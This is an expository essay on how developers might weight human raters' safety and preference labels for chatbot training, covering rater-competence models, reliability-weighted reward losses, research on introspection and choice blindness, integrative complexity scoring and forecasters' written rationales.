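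MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) works on a similar principle but assumes that a rater either knows an item's true label or answers out of habit. For example, a rater who knows the answer 60% of the time and otherwise clicks "safe" 90% of the time will say "unsafe" on 64% of unsafe items and 4% of safe ones. An "unsafe" from this rater therefore multiplies the odds that the item is unsafe by 16, while a "safe" multiplies the odds that it is safe by less than 3. MACE keeps every rater and weights them by competence, as *What is the ground truth?* (2021) explains. According to *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds. Exploring Model Label Variation* (2023), MACE's labels are usually more accurate than majority votes.

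A related model, GLAD, also accounts for the difficulty of the item. It sets the log-odds of a correct label to the rater's ability multiplied by the item's easiness. Easiness varies by item rather than by label, so the weights of everyone who labels an item grow or shrink together. This changes how sure the developer should be of the result but doesn't change which label wins the vote.

These methods fail when most raters share a mistake. If A and B keep missing hidden ingredients, the software will score C as unreliable and reduce C's weight on later items. Someone who checked C's rationale could correct this.

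Asking a rater the same question twice tests their consistency without comparing them with other people. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for preference labels, on which careful people may disagree. If 70% of people prefer one answer, a careful rater agrees with an equally careful expert only 58% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But a careful rater with stable preferences should give the same answer twice. The check catches random clicking, but A would presumably pass it by calling the paracetamol answer safe both times.

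Stated confidence is easy to collect and applies to a single label. If people who say they are 90% sure are right 90% of the time, their labels should get a weight of 2.20, enough to outvote two average raters. If they are right only 70% of the time, that weight is more than two and a half times what it should be. Developers would need gold questions to measure how often these raters are right, and could then adjust the weights for each rater's overconfidence.

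The psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec and colleagues developed the "surprisingly popular" method for questions that most people get wrong. Raters give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 30 of 100 raters notice the hidden ingredient and say "unsafe". They know it is easy to miss, so they predict that 35% of raters will say "unsafe". The other 70 see no problem and predict that 5% will. The average prediction is 14%, but 30% actually say "unsafe", so the method chooses that answer.

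This method can recover C's answer without anyone reading C's reasons. But 30 overcautious raters who know they are stricter than most could produce the same figures, and the method would then choose the wrong label. It also needs an extra answer from every rater and far more than three raters per item.

### Reliability weights in training

A developer who trains a reward model can skip the vote and give each label its own weight. Adding weights to the Bradley–Terry loss for chosen and rejected responses, and summing over the individual labels $i$, gives the weighted preference loss:

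$$L = -\sum_i w_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{c,i}) - r(x_i, y_{r,i})\big)$$

The weights can matter here even when they couldn't change the outcome of a vote. Suppose a rater with a weight of 0.92 prefers one response and two raters with weights of 0.77 prefer the other. With equal weights, the loss for this pair is lowest when the model gives the minority's choice a 33% chance of being preferred. With these weights, that chance is 37%, so the model still favours the majority's response, but slightly less strongly.

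*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a loss of this kind in which the weight reflects how consistent a rater is, for example over time and when the wording changes. Shejole and colleagues instead put reliability inside the formula, multiplying the difference between the two scores by a number from −1 to 1 for each rater. A rater at 0 is guessing, and one at −1 systematically picks the worse response, so the model learns from the reverse of their labels. A single number can therefore give a rater different accuracies on easy and hard pairs. For example, a rater at 0.5 picks the better response 73% of the time when the scores are 2 points apart and 56% of the time when they are 0.5 apart.

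Reversing labels carries a risk. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) use a similar number to train simulated robots, and they point out that the data fit equally well if the software swaps the sign of every score and every rater's reliability. The software would then keep the adversarial raters' labels and reverse everyone else's. Their method needs reliable raters to outnumber adversarial ones. When they did, it chose the correct signs in about 99% of the synthetic settings.

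Two recent studies used estimates of rater reliability to train chatbots, both without a separate reward model. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used Dawid and Skene's approach on MultiPref, which has 227 raters. Their software inferred the preferred response for each pair, dropped pairs that looked like ties, and gave pairs more weight in the loss when reliable raters agreed. Their main measure was how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4's, corrected for length. For one small model, this rate was 35.6% with ordinary training and 38.3% with their method. Dropping the labels that raters had said they were least confident about gave 36.1%.

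The weights themselves seem to have contributed little to this improvement. With weights but no inferred labels, the model scored 35.8%, almost the same as with ordinary training, and did slightly worse on a second test. With inferred labels but no weights, it scored 37.5%. The inference also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, so much of the benefit may come from dropping doubtful pairs. Huang and colleagues also found improvements on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters. They treated each label's position in the record as a rater, and it is hard to see how this could find the better raters if different people filled the same position.

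*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct from the rater's estimated reliability and the model's own estimate of which response is better. If the rater is 90% reliable and the model rates the two responses equally, the label is 90% likely to be correct. If the model gives the rater's choice only a 10% chance of being better, that probability falls to 50%. Below 50%, training pushes the model towards the response the rater rejected, whereas a small weight in the ordinary loss would still push it slightly towards the rater's choice.

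On MultiPref, this raised the same length-corrected measure from 36.7% to 41.1% for one model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for another. The largest improvement, from 28.5% to 35.5%, was on a dataset with no rater identities, where the method treated all the labels as one person's. That suggests that judging individual labels matters more than knowing which raters are reliable, although the datasets differ in other ways too. The result also depended on the starting guess about reliability, with 90% giving 35.5% and 55%, 75% and 99% all giving about 31%.

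If the model has also missed the paracetamol in the cold remedy, relying on its estimate means treating C's correct label as a probable mistake. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. A rationale might counteract this by raising the starting estimate for a particular label, but neither their method nor Huang and colleagues' uses anything the raters wrote.

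## What a stated reason says about the person who gave it

Scoring rationales makes sense only if raters who judge correctly tend to write different rationales from raters who judge wrongly (premise 2). This would most obviously happen if raters knew what led to their judgment and wrote it down. Since the 1970s, psychologists have collected many cases in which people don't know what led to their judgment but readily give a reason when asked.

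### Causes, reasons and justifications

The cause of a judgment is whatever produced it, the person's reason is what they believe produced it, and their justification is what they write to satisfy a reader.

Suppose the chatbot's polite, orderly tone made Rater B trust the paracetamol answer. B may sincerely believe that the correct dose was the reason. Because B expects someone to check the work, B's written justification also includes fluids and seeing a doctor, which B thought of only while writing. B hasn't lied, but the developer sees only the justification and can't easily infer from it what caused B's trust or what B believes caused it.

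### How well people know their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their judgments by applying general theories about what usually influences a judgment. In one experiment, women read a file about a job applicant and rated her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Other women, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how such details would affect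 their own judgments.

The readers' reports had a correlation with the real effects of the details of 0.94 for intelligence, −0.31 for likeability, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. The women who had only guessed did about as well as the readers on every quality. Each correlation rests on just five averages, one per detail, so the low figures are very rough, and averages can't show whether any individual reader knew what had influenced her rating. But a plausible explanation for the high figure is that people share clear ideas about what should count as a sign of intelligence. Applying a safety label under a written rule is probably more like rating intelligence, while choosing between two pleasant replies is more like rating likeability.

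The stockings experiment has attracted the most criticism. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that position may not have been the cause, because people may have compared the pairs from left to right and switched whenever the next pair seemed as good as the last. A commentary published with their article adds that the task practically invited people to make up a reason, since no pair was better than any other. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about people who do have a reason, as Rater C does. We may learn more about raters who must choose between two equally good answers. Some of NVIDIA's raters presumably had to do this, because their scale had no option for a tie.

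Other critics object to the wider argument. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A person could be aware of comparing two pairs of stockings without knowing what caused them to prefer one. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies don't show that accurate reports are impossible.

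The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports but trusted some kinds much more than others. People who say what they are thinking while they work on a problem, or immediately afterwards, can report thoughts still in short-term memory. When asked to explain why they did something, they often have to infer an answer. A rater's stated reason is the less trustworthy kind, because the rater usually writes it after judging and in answer to a "why" question. A developer who wanted to know how raters think could have a few of them talk through their work, though this would be too slow for every label.

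More recent evidence suggests that people know their own reasons better than earlier studies indicated. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. The researchers estimated from the choices how much each attribute had mattered to each person, and compared these estimates with what the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

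Observers saw the same choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, but their reports were less accurate than the participants' own, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. People therefore seem to know something about their own choices that others can't infer from watching them, which contradicts the result with the job applicant. However, the participants had been told to pay attention to how they chose, and they rated a ready-made list of attributes instead of explaining their choices in their own words. Morris and colleagues also found that reasoning ability didn't predict who reported accurately, so a clever-sounding rationale isn't necessarily more faithful to how the person chose.

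### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately on 13% of these trials. Counting everyone who reported a suspicion later, they detected no more than 26% of the swaps.

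The rest mostly explained a choice they hadn't made, an effect the researchers call choice blindness. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had, so they can't have been describing their original reason. Others mentioned a feature of the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while looking at a face that wasn't smiling.

The researchers compared these explanations with those for choices they hadn't switched. Independent judges, who didn't know which were which, found no difference in detail, emotion or certainty. Average length was also similar, at 38 characters for switched choices and 33 for unswitched ones. A simple text score would probably measure these same features, which didn't distinguish genuine reasons from invented ones here. But the explanations were very short, and there is no correct answer about which face is more attractive, so the experiment can't show whether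 people who judge correctly explain themselves differently from people who judge wrongly.

The effect extends beyond faces to food and drink. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly switched jams and teas after people had chosen between them, and people detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. Similarly, a rater who clicks the wrong button might write a fluent defence of the answer they meant to reject.

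### When giving reasons changes the judgment

Asking for reasons can also change what people prefer. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about their choice of university major. It gives the correlation between students' ratings and experts' rankings as 0.55 for those who wrote about their major and 0.11 for those who analysed the jams.

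One explanation is that students who had to give reasons focused on qualities that are easy to put into words, such as chunkiness, and rated the jams accordingly. Their ratings did fit their stated reasons closely. So a rationale can agree with its label because writing the rationale changed the label.

In a second study, Wilson and Schooler compared 243 students' preferences for college courses with expert opinion. As in the first study, analysing their reasons made students agree less with the experts. Evaluating every attribute of every course also reduced agreement, and seems to have made the courses look more alike. Long checklists may therefore cause problems similar to those of written reasons.

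The jam experiment can show only so much about raters. Agreement with experts is a doubtful standard for taste, just as nobody can be wrong about which poem they prefer. Most students also tasted all five jams before writing their reasons, so they may have forgotten some of the flavours. In an early version, students who wrote after each jam agreed more with the experts, but there were only five such students. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) also acknowledge that a changed attitude isn't necessarily worse, since it might be better informed.

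A related effect, in which describing a face makes it harder to recognise, has been replicated. In Alogna, Attaya and colleagues' *Registered Replication Report* (2014), people who described a robber immediately after seeing the robbery were 4% less likely to pick him out later than people who hadn't described him. Those who wrote the description 20 minutes later were 16% less likely to.

Developers can partly protect labels by recording them before asking for a rationale, but raters who know the question is coming may still look for reasons that are easy to state. On the paracetamol answer, though, having to explain why the answer is safe might help by leading Rater A to reread the user's question. Some experiments have found that asking for rationales improves labels.

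### What a rationale can show anyway

The proposal can work only if raters write different justifications when they are right than when they are wrong. That can happen even if the justifications are poor accounts of how the raters decided. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues rely on a similar distinction in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. They distrust forecasters' later accounts of their own reasoning, so they score what the forecasters wrote at the time.

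Eyewitness research is a good test because people can recognise faces without being able to say much about how. In *Beyond the confidence-accuracy relation*, Ayala, Smith and Wells tried to tell correct police lineup decisions from incorrect ones using the witness's confidence, the time they took and the words they used to justify the decision. Each signal helped independently of the other two, and all three together worked best. Witnesses who were right tended to use absolute language (something like "that's him"), while those who were wrong tended to compare people in the lineup ("he looks the most like him").

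*The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses* (Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson, 2022) also found that witnesses' verbal statements of confidence added information beyond numerical confidence and response time. This is some support for the fourth premise, that rationales improve on signals that are easier to collect. But the statements were more informative when they came from people who were good at recognising faces. If the same is true of raters, a developer who uses one scoring formula for everyone will trust weaker raters' explanations too much.

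What people write about may matter too. In *Analysis of Identification Accuracy*, participants watched a video of a theft and tried to identify the thief. The quality and detail of what they wrote after the identification predicted whether they had picked the right person, classifying 70% of identifications correctly, while the features of their descriptions of the thief did not. How impressive the 70% is depends on how many identifications were correct. Still, the result suggests that a developer should ask raters about the particular judgment instead of collecting a general writing sample.

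The lineup results also show the risk of deciding in advance what good reasons look like. A scorer who gave credit for comparing alternatives might have favoured the witnesses who were wrong. Ayala and colleagues had to train their classifier on decisions they knew to be right or wrong, and a developer would need gold labels to do the same. Recognising a face is very different from checking medical advice, where weighing alternatives may well help.

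In the paracetamol example, C's rationale shows knowledge because it states a checkable fact about cold remedies. It also shows attention because it connects the answer to the remedy the user is already taking, which neither A nor B mentions. A scorer who knows nothing about medicine could notice this connection, so they wouldn't be giving it a high mark only because they already knew the right label. B's rationale shows some effort, but B described the answer instead of checking it against the question.

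A developer could test how much a rationale adds by using observers, as in the psychology experiments. The observers would see the question, the chatbot's answer and a rater's label, and try to write the rationale. Most people could produce something like A's from the word "safe" alone. Given only C's label, "unsafe", they might guess that the dose was too high, or that the chatbot should have sent the person to a doctor sooner. If people can't reconstruct a rationale from its label, the rationale probably contains information about what the rater knew or noticed.

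That information may be better evidence about the label than about the rater. Suppose C is nervous about all medical advice, decided on "unsafe" straight away and found the hidden ingredient only when looking for a justification. The label is still right, and the rationale is good evidence for it. But C will also mark harmless medical answers as unsafe, so giving C's future labels more weight because of this rationale will make some future labels worse. A's silence about the ingredient is ambiguous too, because A might know what cold remedies contain and assume that everyone reads the packet.

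### Length, effort, schooling and first language

Even if well-scored rationales tend to accompany accurate labels, better reasoning may not be the cause. Several other rater traits affect both writing and judgment, and each could create a correlation or hide one.

| Trait | How it could create a correlation | How it could hide one | A useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Careful raters write more, and long texts contain more of whatever the scorer counts | An expert needs only one sentence | Compare rationales of the same length |
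| Effort | Raters who try harder both judge and write better | Some raters put their effort into the prose | Time the reading and the writing separately |
| Education | Schooling improves both prose and factual knowledge | Educated raters write well on subjects they don't know | Test knowledge of the subject |
| Verbal skill | Good readers notice details and also write well | Fluent writers make wrong labels sound right | Score each rater's writing on an unrelated topic |
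| First language | Some raters misread English questions and write plainer English | Accurate raters lose marks for their English | Compare raters who share a first language |

Length alone could explain a promising correlation between rationale scores and accuracy. Suppose scores correlate at 0.6 with length, length correlates at 0.3 with accuracy, and nothing else connects scores to accuracy. Scores will then correlate at 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 with accuracy, but this correlation will disappear among rationales of equal length. In forecasting research, word count tends to predict accuracy, though only weakly.

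A developer who only wants to predict accuracy might not mind this. But the fourth premise would be false, because counting words takes much less work than scoring arguments.

A rater's first language matters for fairness as well as accuracy, because a score that rewards varied vocabulary or complex sentences partly measures command of English. Suppose half the raters write in a second language and, for that reason alone, score one standard deviation lower than the others, though they are equally accurate. Suppose also that the score has a correlation of 0.2 with accuracy within each group, and that accuracy again averages 70% with a standard deviation of eight percentage points. Across all raters, the correlation would fall only to 0.18, which the developer would hardly notice, but an average second-language writer would get about 7% less weight than an equally accurate first-language writer.

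The bias can also hide a real signal. If the second-language writers were 6.4 percentage points more accurate, perhaps because many had trained as nurses abroad, the correlation across all raters would be zero, even though it would still be 0.2 within each group. The developer would wrongly conclude that the rationales contained no information.

Letting people write in their first language, as OpenAI did in its collective alignment project, removes part of the problem if the scorer works equally well in each language. To check for bias, a developer could ask bilingual raters to explain the same label in English and in their first language, have a professional translate the first-language version into English, and score the two English texts. If the translations score higher, the scorer is penalising the raters' English.

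The most useful control is to compare raters with themselves. If a rater's labels are more accurate on items where their rationales score above their own average, education, general verbal skill and first language can't explain the difference, because they don't change from one item to the next. Item difficulty could explain it, since an easy item may produce both a correct label and a clear explanation. The developer therefore needs several raters on each item, to check whether raters whose rationales are unusually good for them are also right more often than others who labelled the same item. Rationale length and rater effort still vary from label to label and need their own controls.

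## Integrative complexity

Integrative complexity is one quality a developer could look for when scoring rationales. It is the degree to which a text recognises several perspectives and connects them. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, and researchers have scored it in texts ranging from student essays to diplomatic messages. Among the rationales about the paracetamol answer, Rater C's would score highest.

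### The scale

Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, describe two components of integrative complexity. Differentiation means seeing more than one dimension of a subject or taking more than one perspective on it. Integration means connecting these, for example by describing a trade-off between them or a broader idea that covers both. Scorers judge the text's structure, not whether its conclusion is right.

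*The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (2009) combines the two components in one scale from 1 to 7. A text that scores 1 has neither, and one that scores 3 has differentiation without integration. A text that scores 5 connects the perspectives explicitly. One that scores 7 also gives a general principle that explains the connections and may show where they stop applying. Scorers give a 2, 4 or 6 when the writer only implies what the next higher score requires.

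Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock, the chatbot explains, and raters judge whether the answer is safe. These invented rationales should score 1, 3, 5 and 7:

- Score 1, unsafe: "Burglars pick locks. A chatbot should never explain how."
- Score 3, safe: "A burglar could use this. But people also lock themselves out, and not everyone can afford a locksmith."
- Score 5, safe: "More detail would help people who are locked out, but it would also help burglars. The answer strikes a fair balance by covering a basic lock and leaving out high-security ones."
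- Score 7, safe: "How-to answers help honest and dishonest people alike, so what matters is how much each group gains. Burglars can force a door, so they gain little here, while someone locked out gains a lot. The balance shifts with the method: for cloning car keys, thieves would gain far more than owners, and the same reasoning would make the answer unsafe."

A rater could defend the opposite label at any of these levels. The last rationale is longer than the 50 words that the HelpSteer3 project allowed, and high scores are rare even when people can write more. For years, researchers mostly measured complexity by having people write for one to three minutes on each of several topics, and Suedfeld and colleagues report that in most of these studies the majority of scores fell between 1 and 2. Raters' rationales would probably fall in a similarly narrow range, so their scores would do little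 to distinguish one rater from another.

### Scoring by people

In the University of British Columbia's *Complexity Scoring Guidelines*, experienced scorers explain the official scores for a set of practice paragraphs. A list of reasons for one opinion doesn't count as differentiation. A text can't score above 3, however many perspectives it includes, unless the writer connects them. A writer who mentions other views only to dismiss them still gets a 1.

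Under these rules, Rater A scores 1. Rater B probably also scores 1, because B's rationale is longer but lists only merits. Rater C scores 2 or 3 for explaining when the dose would be fine and why this case is different. The scale therefore avoids the mistake of rewarding B for length.

Scorers train for up to two weeks, and qualify when their scores reach a correlation of 0.85 with an expert's. Trained people can therefore score complexity reliably, as the third premise requires, though at some expense. Even experts disagree about some texts. One practice paragraph had an official score of 3 for years, until participants at a workshop in May 2000 decided that a 4 was also defensible. Suedfeld and colleagues warn that scorers' reactions to what a text says may influence their scores. A scorer who agrees with C about cold remedies might see more structure in C's rationale than is there.

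### Scoring by software

AutoIC, a program released in 2014, replaces the trained scorer with a list of more than 3,500 words and phrases. Each paragraph starts with a score of 1, and the program adds points according to how strongly a phrase suggests complexity. "On the other hand" adds 2, because people rarely write it without contrasting two views. Any number of phrases that suggest differentiation can raise the score only to 3, and a higher score requires phrases that suggest integration, such as "integrated with".

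On average, AutoIC's scores correlate with human scores at 0.46 for single paragraphs and 0.82 for whole documents, where many of the errors cancel out. It should therefore work better for rating a person over many rationales than for picking out one good label. If human-scored complexity correlated at 0.2 with whether a label is correct, and everything else in AutoIC's score were noise, its score for a single paragraph would correlate with correctness at only 0.2 × 0.46, or about 0.09. Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, concluded that human scoring is accurate enough to be worth the extra time when the aim is to predict how a crisis will end. A current language model may do better than AutoIC because it can follow an argument instead of matching phrases, but a developer would need to check it against trained scorers.

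Length is a bigger problem for the AutoIC scoring software than for human scorers. Human scores rise with word count and sentence length, but Suedfeld and colleagues say that these explain only a small part of the variation. When Karvetski and colleagues ran AutoIC on forecasters' rationales and averaged the scores for each person, the averages had a correlation above 0.70 with word count.

Two of these rationales concern whether North Korea would test a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote that the country had no fear of testing and would probably do so again, and this rationale scored 1.5 on AutoIC. Another forecaster's rationale, which weighed North Korea's wish for attention against the risk of trouble with China, scored 4. The second seems more complex, but it is also about twice as long.

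### Two kinds of complexity

*Two ways to be complex and why they matter* (2008) distinguishes two types of complexity, either of which can give a text a particular score. Dialectical complexity comes from tension between competing perspectives, while elaborative complexity comes from developing a single perspective in a complex way. Karvetski and colleagues describe dialectical complexity as having more "howevers" and elaborative complexity as having more "moreovers". They also credit the distinction to a study of Winston Churchill by Tetlock and Tyler.

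B could become elaboratively complex without considering any risk. The British Columbia scorers gave a 4 to a paragraph that described several distinct merits of a United Nations resolution and implied that together they explained why "we could not vote against it". B could do the same by explaining how the answer's accuracy, tone and advice about doctors each protect the user, and how they work together.

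Only dialectical complexity should protect people from overconfidence. Suppose a rater starts out undecided, and each reason they think of doubles the odds of the label it supports. A rater who thinks of only four reasons, all for "unsafe", will reach odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. A rater who also thinks of two reasons for "safe" will end at 4 to 1, or 80%. More reasons for "unsafe" would only make the first rater more certain. Karvetski and colleagues cite research consistent with this, in which people who wrote with more dialectical complexity tended to be less confident and less extreme in their views, while those who wrote with more elaborative complexity tended to be more confident and more extreme.

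Lower confidence helps only people who are overconfident. Karvetski and colleagues cite psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on expert political judgment to support the claim that geopolitical forecasters are more often overconfident than underconfident. They also find that dialectical complexity is associated with better forecasts.

Weighing the other side may improve labels less than it improves forecasts. If "unsafe" is right 80% of the time in cases like the one above, a forecaster who says 80% will have an average Brier score of 0.16, and one who says 94% will have 0.18. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. But if the same two people could only click "safe" or "unsafe", both would click "unsafe". Weighing the other side improves a label only when it changes the rater's mind, as it might if A stopped to ask what could go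 wrong and thought of the cold remedy.

### Crises and accountability

The best-known early studies of complexity concern war. Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored the complexity of diplomatic messages from two crises that led to war (1914 and 1950) and three that ended peacefully (1911, 1948 and 1962). Leaders' messages were less complex in the crises that led to war. Complexity fell as the 1914 crisis reached its climax, but rose at the same stage of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995), in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, later found that American leaders generally maintained moderate complexity despite the stress.

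Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977), in *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, found a similar pattern in United Nations speeches about the Middle East, whose complexity generally fell in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973. They sampled speeches by Israel, Egypt, Syria, the United States and the Soviet Union from twenty years between 1947 and 1976.

These findings provide little evidence about accuracy. Five crises are a small sample, and a war doesn't prove that a leader misjudged the situation. The decision to fight may also have caused the simpler language, since a government that has already chosen war no longer needs to weigh alternatives and may want to sound determined.

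*Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) is more useful because it tested people's judgments against known answers. Participants saw how real test-takers had answered 16 items on a personality test, then predicted their answers to 16 more. Some participants learned before seeing any answers that they would have to justify their predictions, some learned this only after seeing the first 16, and the rest expected to stay anonymous. Those who knew from the start formed more complex impressions of the test-takers, predicted more accurately and had more appropriate confidence in their predictions than either of the other groups. According to a later article by Tetlock and a colleague, the increase in complexity helped to explain both improvements.

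This is some of the best early evidence for the second premise, but it supports asking for reasons more directly than weighting by them. The researchers raised complexity by changing what people expected, so the result doesn't show that when two raters get the same instructions, the one with more complex reasons is more accurate. The finding suggests that developers should tell raters, before they read the item, that they will be asked for a rationale. Developers can still record the label before the rationale.

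The benefit for accuracy may not be general either. Ruscio (2000) had 112 people make clinical predictions and found that accountability improved how well their confidence matched their performance under some conditions, but was unrelated to accuracy. Accuracy and the way people weighted the information did differ with their "need for cognition", roughly how much they enjoy hard thinking.

### When simple judgments are right

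Complex thinking can also make judgments worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert. They told some participants only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others also read facts that people in a pretest had judged useless for predicting grades, such as that Robert was cheerful or had never dated anyone for longer than two months. Half the participants expected an interview about their impressions afterwards, and the other half knew their answers were confidential.

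The useless facts pulled predictions towards the average of 3.0, although Robert's study hours hadn't changed. The table gives the average distance of the predictions from 3.0, in grade points.

| Participants | Study hours only | With useless facts added | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected no interview | 0.58 | 0.32 | 45% |
| Expected an interview | 0.62 | 0.11 | 82% |

Participants who expected an interview also wrote more complex impressions when they had the useless facts, averaging 2.10 compared with 1.50. Among everyone who read those facts, complexity correlated at −0.46 with how far their predictions were from 3.0, so the more complex thinkers let the useless facts influence them more. Their written thoughts suggest how the facts influenced them. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which might hurt his grades, and another decided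 that his cheerfulness meant he was superficial. The results were similar when participants judged whether a therapy patient was likely to be a child abuser.

When the extra facts were relevant and pointed the same way as the study hours, participants who expected an interview made more extreme predictions than the others. They were using whatever information they had, not just being cautious, and they got no better at telling what mattered. Tetlock and Boettger acknowledge in the students' defence that people normally assume they won't be given irrelevant information. Raters can't safely assume this about chatbot conversations, which are full of details irrelevant to the rule. If the user with the cold had mentioned being a careful person who loves gardening, a rater who tried to weigh everything might have worried less about a double dose.

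For a plain rule violation, the best rationale may be a single sentence. Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to ask for passwords, and the chatbot asks for one. "It asks for the user's password, which the rules forbid" is a complete justification. It would score 1 at most, and a strict scorer might reject it, because the British Columbia guidelines treat pure description as unscorable. To reach a 3, the rater would have to invent a second perspective. If the developer used the scores as weights, one rater who called the answer safe in a rationale that scored 3 would outweigh two who noticed the violation and wrote a sentence each.

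Moral questions raise the same difficulty. In the United States before the Civil War, an abolitionist who wrote that slavery was evil and must end at once, without conceding anything, would have scored 1. A politician who described a trade-off between the freedom of enslaved people and the survival of the Union could have scored 5. Few people today would prefer the politician's judgment. But simplicity is no sign of being right either. In the 1930s Churchill was uncompromising both about the danger from Hitler and about keeping India under British rule.

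Complexity may also depend on a person's political views. Tetlock (1984) scored confidential interviews with 89 British members of parliament. Moderate socialists discussed policy in the most complex terms, followed by moderate conservatives, while extreme socialists and extreme conservatives scored lowest. He suggests that people think in more complex terms when they hold several values that can conflict, because someone who puts one value far above the others has fewer trade-offs to describe. Weighting safety labels by complexity could therefore favour raters with moderate views on privacy or free speech, whether or not they apply the rules more accurately.

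### The person, the topic and the audience

Giving each rater a single weight makes sense only if complexity is a fairly stable trait. Suedfeld and colleagues report that when people write twice on topics from the same area, their scores correlate in the 0.80s or 0.90s. Across different areas, the correlations range from the 0.40s to the 0.70s. Some people write more complexly than others, but a developer who scored raters on medical conversations couldn't assume that the same people would score highest on hate speech.

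Complexity also depends on how much material a person has to discuss. In Tetlock and Boettger's grade experiment, impressions had an average complexity of 1.38 when participants knew only Robert's study hours, and between 1.75 and 1.98 when they knew more. Expecting an interview made no difference to complexity when there was only one fact to discuss. A rater who gets long, messy conversations will therefore score higher than an equally thoughtful rater who gets short ones, unless the developer compares only raters who labelled the same items.

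Working conditions also affect scores. Suedfeld and colleagues expect time pressure, distraction and fatigue to lower them, and note that people write more complexly when they have had time to plan. A developer could use some of this, since tired or hurried raters probably make more mistakes. The effect of a rater's expected audience is harder to use. Suppose a developer buys labels from two contractors, and only one tells its raters that a reviewer will question them about their reasons. Those raters will probably write more complex rationales, and the developer would then give their labels more weight because of what their contractor told them.

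## The written reasons of accurate forecasters

Forecasting tournaments offer the best evidence on whether people who judge more accurately also write different reasons (premise 2). Entrants give the probability of a future event, such as a missile test before a certain date, and many add a rationale. Researchers can later compare the forecasts with what happened, so they don't need a proxy for the truth. Someone who scores a rationale before the event also can't give it a high mark just because the forecast turned out to be accurate.

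Researchers usually compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. Entrants choose their own questions, so simply comparing their Brier scores would favor those who choose easy ones.

### Telling forecasters apart by their writing

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) studied 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, who had together made 55,099 forecasts with a rationale of more than about ten words. The researchers ranked the users by accuracy and trained several models to tell the best from the worst by their writing alone.

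Guessing would be right half the time. The strongest model, an early language model called BERT, was right 77% of the time for the top and bottom 200 forecasters, 70% for the top and bottom 500, and 65% for the top and bottom 1,000. The larger groups are harder because they include many people close to average.

A developer would often want to judge a new rater who has written very little, so another of the researchers' tests is more relevant. They trained the models on some forecasters' rationales, then gave them only the earliest rationale from each of the others. Of the 100 people BERT ranked highest, 67 were in the more accurate half, compared with 62 when people were ranked by the Brier score of that same forecast. The gap is too small to mean much, so one rationale was about as informative as one graded forecast, but nobody can grade a forecast until the outcome is known. Neither is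 strong evidence, since picking at random would have given about 50, and a single gold question is also weak evidence about a rater.

The top 500 forecasters wrote longer rationales than the bottom 500, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks compared with 47. They used more numbers, quoted outside sources more often, wrote less emotionally and referred more to past events. Phrases that indicated a good forecaster included "based on the" and "it seems unlikely", while "it will be" and "will continue to" indicated a poor one.

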